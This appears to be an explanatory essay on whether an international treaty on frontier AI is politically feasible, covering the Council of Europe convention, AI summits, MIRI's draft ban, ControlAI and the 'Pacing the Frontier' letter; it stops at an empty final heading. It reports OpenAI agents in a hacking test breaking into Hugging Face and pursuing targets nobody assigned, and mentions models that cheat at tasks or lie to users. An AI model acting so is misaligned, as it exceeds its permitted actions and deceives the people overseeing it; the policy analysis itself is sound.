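# The political feasibility of an international treaty on frontier AI

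## What a treaty on frontier AI would be, and what exists today

A treaty on frontier AI would be an agreement, binding under international law, in which states accept limits or duties concerning the most capable AI systems and their development. No such treaty exists as of early December 2026. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which has not taken effect because too few governments have ratified it, and which does not cover most AI development. Four AI summits have also produced non-binding declarations. Proposals for something stronger range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to narrow arrangements between the United States and China, and their supporters disagree about what is worth having and what governments would accept.

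### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building more capable ones. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose system can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and operating a web browser. Because the most capable systems keep changing, a treaty's drafters need a measure that inspectors can apply to future models, not just a list of existing ones.

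Many drafters choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the totals are so large that engineers write them as powers of ten. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at about 40% of its peak speed, so a thousand of them need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft sets two compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs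 approval and is monitored, and training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, exceeded that ceiling, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the draft's estimate. The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, but it allows developers to exceed it if they take on duties such as risk assessment.

Thresholds of this kind become outdated, as better algorithms and data let developers get more capability each year from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because, they concede, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they would let the parties change the limits later.

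Superintelligence is AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and definitions differ in ways that would matter in a legal text. Scher and colleagues describe it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but a developer could argue that a system with one remaining weakness does not meet that definition. Partly for this reason, their draft restricts large training runs and certain kinds of research rather than relying on the definition. Inspectors can look for these activities before a superintelligent system exists.

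Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, has adopted the usage and explains that SI is commonly known as AI. VOA sometimes prints the president's term as one word, so the spelling doesn't show which meaning is intended. One VOA article reports both Donald Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and a call by Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, to ban artificial superintelligence. Although the two statements sound like direct answers to each other, Trump meant all AI, including chatbots and military software, while Ansari meant a kind of system that does not exist yet.

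### What form an agreement could take

Under international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states that they intend to be legally binding, whatever its title. In American constitutional practice, the word covers only agreements that need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so an agreement can be a treaty under international law without being one in the American sense.

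The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty in the international sense. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, explains that signing a treaty already obliges a state, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The full set of duties applies only once the state has ratified the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, and the treaty is in force.

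A US president can also conclude an executive agreement, which doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Internationally, such an agreement is as binding as a treaty the Senate has approved, but it is less secure at home because a president can conclude it without any support from the other party. Trump left the Paris Agreement, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office in 2025. Presidents can also withdraw from treaties the Senate has approved, as Trump did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, but a two-thirds vote is evidence of support that could outlast one administration.

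A political commitment, such as the New Delhi Declaration that closed the AI summit of February 2026, creates no legal duty. A government that ignores one breaks no law and risks only its reputation. Some commitments are not even written down. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Political commitments can still be useful. Governments have coordinated their limits on missile exports since 1987 through the Missile Technology Control Regime, which is also only a political commitment. But they cannot legally compel a reluctant state to keep such a commitment, and a state that is giving up part of a military or commercial lead will probably want more than a political commitment.

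### What political feasibility means

The political feasibility of a treaty depends on whether governments would sign it, whether their legislatures would approve it, and whether the parties would comply and stay in. Agreements have failed at each stage. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first nuclear test. Even if governments agree on an AI treaty, it could still fail because legislatures reject it or parties violate it or withdraw.

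A treaty's political feasibility is a separate question from whether it is desirable or technically possible. Someone can want a ban on superintelligence and expect governments to refuse it, or think a ban harmful and fear that a frightened public will get one. Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they say that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

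In practice the questions overlap in two places. The first is verification, or how parties check that the others comply. If inspectors cannot find a hidden training run, that technical gap becomes a political problem, because few legislators will vote to restrain their own companies on trust. The second is the treaty's drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the United States would cede its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. They think the proposal is worth these drawbacks, but a senator from a state with many data centres may vote against it because of them.

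Feasibility also depends on what the treaty requires. Governments more readily sign agreements that require little of them, as existing instruments show, so the number of signatures on an agreement is a poor guide to what they would accept on frontier AI.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The member states negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China.

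The convention addresses how government and company use of AI affects people. Parties must keep AI activities consistent with human rights, assess risks, give people enough information to challenge decisions an AI system makes about them, and ensure that users know when they are dealing with a machine. The text sets no compute threshold and no limit on model capability, although it allows national authorities to ban particular applications.

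The convention's exclusions matter more for frontier AI than its duties, because they leave out most of the activity that a frontier treaty would have to govern. Under Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", which includes training a new frontier model, is also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies outside government contracts, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Wade Hoxtell (2025) of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, expected the exemptions for most private-sector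 activity to limit the treaty's effect.

Even so, ratification has been slow. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories: the European Union and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, at a ceremony in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. If four governments, including three member states, deposited their ratifications in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

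Portfolio draws on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments got a reputational benefit as soon as they signed, while ratifying involves parliamentary votes, legal reviews and perhaps new domestic laws. Ratification would also start the work of the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives that would interpret the convention and monitor how parties carry it out. The conference could not act as a court or punish governments, but over time its members could develop shared expectations that individual governments might find uncomfortable.

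The delay is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention also required five ratifications, including three from members, and took two years and seven months to go from opening for signature in November 2001 to entering into force in July 2004. The AI convention would take about as long if it entered into force in April 2027. Even a treaty with broad exemptions and no limits on development takes years to go from signature to legal force, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

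China cannot currently join the convention. Under Articles 30 and 31, only the parties that negotiated it may sign, and other states must wait until it is in force and then receive an invitation to which every party consents. Leaving is much simpler, since a party may give notice at any time and the withdrawal takes effect a little more than three months later.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have had broader participation than the convention, but their commitments have been voluntary. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. At the Paris summit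 in February 2025, China endorsed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States endorsed the closing declaration, as did China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had initially endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the declaration as nonbinding, and the text, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has put online, refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

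The New Delhi declaration has about three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley one, but its subject is different. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI, and almost any government can endorse a declaration about sharing benefits without giving anything up. The longer list therefore doesn't show that states have moved closer to accepting limits. Washington and Beijing both endorsed the declaration, however, which shows that they are still willing to put their names to the same document on AI. The Swiss government has announced that the next summit will meet in Geneva in the first half of 2027, and the United Nations scheduled the first session of its own dialogue on AI governance for the same city in July 2026.

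### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The hazards looked less theoretical after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. These were OpenAI's, and they were running in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI then voluntarily paused its training of new models and could resume when it chose. No international agreement required the pauses or required competitors abroad to do the same. The Council of Europe's convention was not in force, and even if it had been, at most its clause on testing would have applied to the attack. In November the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with consequences for global security,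 according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

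## The case for a treaty that prohibits superintelligence

OpenAI voluntarily paused its training after the Hugging Face attack, and some campaigners think only a worldwide ban would make such restraint dependable. They want states to prohibit building superintelligence and to limit the work that leads to it. Scher and colleagues have drafted a fifteen-article agreement that would do this. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, proposes a looser arrangement. Several hundred prominent people have signed a short statement supporting the principle of a ban.

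### The argument for a worldwide ban

The argument starts from how developers build AI systems. An automated training process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals in its weights or set them by hand. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved easier problems than this one. Users can still trick leading models into breaking the developers' rules, and some models cheat at tasks or lie to users. They think that if the same methods produced a superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival, it would plausibly cause human extinction, either to stop people from building a rival system or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

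Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance would justify a halt, since regulators impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

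A superintelligence that nobody controlled would threaten people everywhere, including in the country that built it. Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, wrote in PoliticsHome that such a system would be "a threat actor in its own right" and that no country could wield it as a weapon. If so, a country cannot protect itself by stopping only its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both halted, without enforcement elsewhere, others might take a couple of years to catch up. Both estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies. Scher and colleagues conclude that the halt must cover every country. Because governments don't trust one another, it also needs inspections and some way of dealing with states that refuse.

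Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin well before the danger is obvious. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training is no longer enough, because inspectors would also have to monitor how people use that model. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after researchers have a record of several years of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

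The argument for prohibition depends on the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence, because a government that expects its own engineers to control one has a reason to build it first.

### What the draft agreement would require

Under Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop states that have not joined.

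Article IV turns this promise into limits on training. It sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, requires monitoring from 10^22, and limits further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect to 10^23. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 ceiling and had released many of them for anyone to download, so no government could take them back. People could keep using these models but not retrain them on a large scale. For a new run in the monitored range, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspectors and use only techniques from an approved list. It would then need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who would have to be physically present. The agreement's technical staff could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ceiling.

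The limits on training would be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. Article V would therefore give governments 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster just below the limit would be of little use for illegal training. Article VI would extend monitoring to chip production, and any factory whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making chips. Under Article VII, inspectors and sensors would check what the chips in declared facilities are doing, and operators would have to switch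 off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and a cluster too small to require declaration could train it in a week. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, training spread across many sites, and faster or more easily made AI chips. An international office would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the banned work, though research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Under Article IX, each government would need an agency to enforce the rules, and American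 and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in former AI companies.

Article III gives control of all this to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. They would pay for the regular budget and oversee a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and approve training runs. Under Article XIII, this body would also test models to see whether the thresholds need to change. Its director could change a threshold for thirty days in an emergency, but a longer change would need both governments' consent. Under Article XIV, the council could amend the agreement by consensus, while other parties could only make recommendations.

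The consensus rule protects the United States and China from each other, but it weakens enforcement against them. Article X lets a party request a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice to a site where it suspects cheating. Since the council must approve the visit by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. Article XI has the same weakness, because the council decides whether a party has broken the rules. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run their own intelligence effort, with full access to the technical body's data.

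Under Article VI, parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the treaty. Members could buy chips and use them under inspection. A non-member that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort under Article XII, sabotage or military attack.

Under Article XV, a party could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still be attacked under Article XII. Scher and colleagues admit that exit is hard to police, as North Korea showed when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China each disable the other's data centres, but leave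 these out of the draft.

### The obstacles its authors concede

In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They left their remark about the lack of political will unchanged when the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

Scher has also described how AI differs from the technologies that earlier treaties restricted. Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. A more capable model is both more useful and more dangerous, and many people do not yet see AI as dangerous. The money at stake is also much greater. Scher put the market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted at about $10 billion, and the value of Nvidia's shares alone at $4 trillion. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company exaggerates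 the gap, but AI companies and their investors clearly have more to lose than the chemical makers did.

Taiwan is another difficulty, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for an industry that matters far more to it than Taiwan's reactors do.

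For these reasons the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, doesn't expect governments to adopt the draft in one step. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would agree on binding limits only after testing inspection methods together, and other countries would join later.

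### ControlAI's looser coalition

ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence but leave most other AI unrestricted. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, calls AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy. He rejects pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development that several company heads endorsed in September 2026, because he thinks a slower route to superintelligence would end in the same danger.

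The ban would also cover precursors, capabilities that could lead to superintelligence. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* gives automated AI research and hacking as examples. Before running a system, companies would have to show that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and developers of advanced AI would need a licence. These rules would therefore restrict other AI more than Miotti's description suggests. OpenAI's agents have already hacked into Hugging Face, so a rule against hacking capabilities would restrict systems that exist today.

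ControlAI and MIRI also differ over where to start. ControlAI wants countries to pass bans at home, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a British law as the first step towards an international agreement. Miotti wants governments to then seek bilateral agreements, backed by "credible deterrence" and by the West's control over the chips that frontier training requires. He says he doesn't want a global regulator. A few willing allies could start without China, and no government would have to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres at the outset. But China would first encounter the ban as a demand backed by pressure on its chip supply, whereas under MIRI's draft it would help to run the system. Unless that pressure worked, Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months would also apply to a Western halt.

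### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work.

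The signatories of the call to prohibit superintelligence are politically diverse. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry. Tens of thousands of members of the public later added their names.

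The signatories could agree partly because the sentence is so short. It doesn't mention a compute threshold, a treaty, inspections or penalties. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or attacks on foreign ones.

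The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but Hardin reports only that 5% support today's unregulated development. People can dislike the lack of regulation without wanting a ban, so the 64% figure is the better measure of support for the statement.

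### Why supporters think governments could agree

Supporters first appeal to states' self-interest. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. On this view, a ban needs little trust or generosity, since each government would want it for its own protection. Scher similarly argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy its owner too.

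They also point out that only a few companies would have to comply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. Scher guessed in 2025 that about three factories produced all the main processors for AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls chips, factories and cloud computing could hold back countries that refuse to join, so not every country would have to sign. But this advantage could shrink because China is building its own chip industry.

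Supporters also believe that political will can change quickly. In its *Summary*, MIRI argues that the will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a surge of public support or better understanding among policymakers could create it. There is some truth in this, but it is hard to use as a forecast because it is consistent with any period in which governments do nothing. People also remember the causes that suddenly succeeded better than those that never did.

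The events of 2026 provide a partial test. In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon resigned as an engineer at the AI company Anthropic. He said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within three days, according to Miotti, more than 70 British parliamentarians had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt ControlAI's bill, which Sobel had introduced that month. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that, according to a summary from Sanders's office, would make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence.

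These legislators acted quickly, but on their own account. The British Parliament has 650 MPs and several hundred peers, so 70 is a small share. Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Miotti also quotes the US vice president, JD Vance, saying "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but Vance was addressing AI companies, and Trump opposes international regulation of AI. A serious security breach and a public warning from inside the industry have so far changed some legislators' demands more than governments' actions.

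Governments would also have to act at the right time and then stay committed. If a crisis led them to agree next month, inspectors would lack the tools to monitor chips remotely, which Scher and colleagues think are two to five years away. Operators would have to admit inspectors permanently or switch off their chips, and the economic cost could turn voters against the agreement. If governments waited too long, AI systems might be doing most AI research, and Scher warns that interviewing human researchers would then reveal much less. Even a well-timed agreement would have to survive decades of elections in the United States, which has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement.

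Both the appeal to self-interest and the hope for a sudden change of mind assume that leaders will accept the danger as real. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), leaves open whether they will. It claims only that stopping the race is realistic if leaders accept the danger.

### Objections to the ban itself

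Even a government that accepted the danger might object that nobody can enforce a ban on something so hard to define. The Statement on Superintelligence applies to AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Miotti means swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. A company could respond to Miotti's definition by claiming that it controls its system. Article II of the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody could safely test.

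Scher and colleagues address this with their limits on training and research, which inspectors can enforce without applying the definition. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended. This works well for large training runs, although it also bans many models that are nowhere near superintelligence. It works less well for research, because someone must still decide whether a new method would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Definitions are a bigger problem for ControlAI, because one of its proposed rules forbids deliberately developing superintelligence, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the developer meant to build.

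Another objection is that the limits on research would restrict what scientists may study and publish. Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but defend these because algorithmic progress would otherwise undo the limits on chips. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Scher acknowledges that American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The precedent also fits AI imperfectly, since AI researchers have published much of their work openly and about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Scher calls verification of the research ban a weak point in the plan.

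Monitoring researchers and data centres could also give governments new means of repression. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but consider the alternative worse, because a superintelligence that did obey its makers might give ten people or fewer unrivalled power.

The most dangerous part of the draft is Article XII, which would let a party sabotage or bomb facilities in another state, even one that never joined, if it had credible evidence of work on superintelligence there. Parties would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a state outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might retaliate. The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

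Scher and colleagues reply that states already use such force and that written rules would restrain them. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Under Article XII, an attacker would normally have to try other measures first, state its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. They also say that an agreement could leave the threat of force unwritten, as similar agreements often do, so negotiators could drop the article and keep the rest. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do, so the threat of force would be least credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

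## The case for narrower agreements first

Governments that would refuse the inspections and threats of force in a full prohibition could still sign a narrower agreement. They might promise to warn one another of serious AI incidents, test models by common standards, or build the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown. They could then tighten the terms as inspection methods improve. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and more than a thousand of the industry's employees have backed versions of this approach. Their support makes the approach harder to dismiss, but it also raises the question of what the companies would gain.

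### Why supporters would start small

A state that reports an accident gives up no capability and suffers some embarrassment at most. The United States and China announced a channel for such reports in September 2026. Common testing standards are more demanding, because developers must let outsiders see how their models behave, but companies could keep training while officials worked out the tests. A limit on development is the most demanding commitment and the hardest to check. If governments began with the less demanding commitments, officials could try out inspection methods before either country's security depended on them. MIRI recommends much the same order, so its dispute with the supporters of narrower agreements is largely about where the sequence should end.

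Testing could also lead to restraint without a permanent ban. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and competitors would pause related work. They would resume only once they had adequate safeguards.

Competition makes this hard to arrange. According to Dawn, Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-funded companies, along with rules on what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it. One company could pause immediately, but that would mostly change who was in the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging consensus among American developers that they may soon need to slow down and that this is too risky for any of them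 to do alone. Because the American developers also compete with Chinese companies, many of their employees turned to the US government.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors. They don't yet ask anyone to slow down, and they don't mention a treaty.

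*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones as of that day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* put the total at 1,224 a day later. It quotes a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). The share was much higher among senior leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's vice-president for AI safety. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

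Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI was more cautious, saying only that the world will need to pace AI if progress accelerates enough "at some point in the future".

Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that its drafters had Washington's recent actions in mind. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. The US government can therefore already slow American companies' releases, but it has no comparable way to slow training abroad.

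The vagueness also helped attract signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to slow down. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need to stop before automated research accelerates out of control, but he still called the letter progress. The signatures are good evidence that many people in the industry want governments to prepare, but they do not show how many would accept a particular limit on their own work.

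### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents pursued targets that nobody had given them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

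In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

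Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from their governments, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

The last step is global coordination, in which democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others. The embedded evaluators could help with global coordination by giving each government evidence about its own companies, though Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

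Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This complicates any deal, because Chinese officials would have to cooperate with a plan meant to keep their country behind. The first reactions from both countries were negative. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

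While the international step stalled, Amodei (2026) outlined US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. A country with such a law would have something definite to offer in negotiations, and its regulators would already know how to apply the rules.

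In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American forecasting group AI Futures Project describes a path from domestic rules to an international deal. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, has published his own estimates of how likely the world is to follow this plan or one of several alternatives. He became more optimistic after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared, though he stresses that his estimates are guesses.

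Miotti and other supporters of a ban object that slowing down does not remove the danger. Amodei replies that researchers could make good use of the time gained. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the risks. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

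The choice between pacing and a long ban depends on how hard alignment is. If researchers can solve it in a few years, pacing may be enough, and a long ban would delay medical and economic benefits for little gain. If it takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think possible, slowing development by a year or two achieves little unless governments are then willing to stop it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this would leave the decision to the company. An agreement could let developers proceed only when they have shown that their safeguards are good enough, which would avoid having to settle in advance how long alignment will take.

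### OpenAI's proposal to limit intelligence

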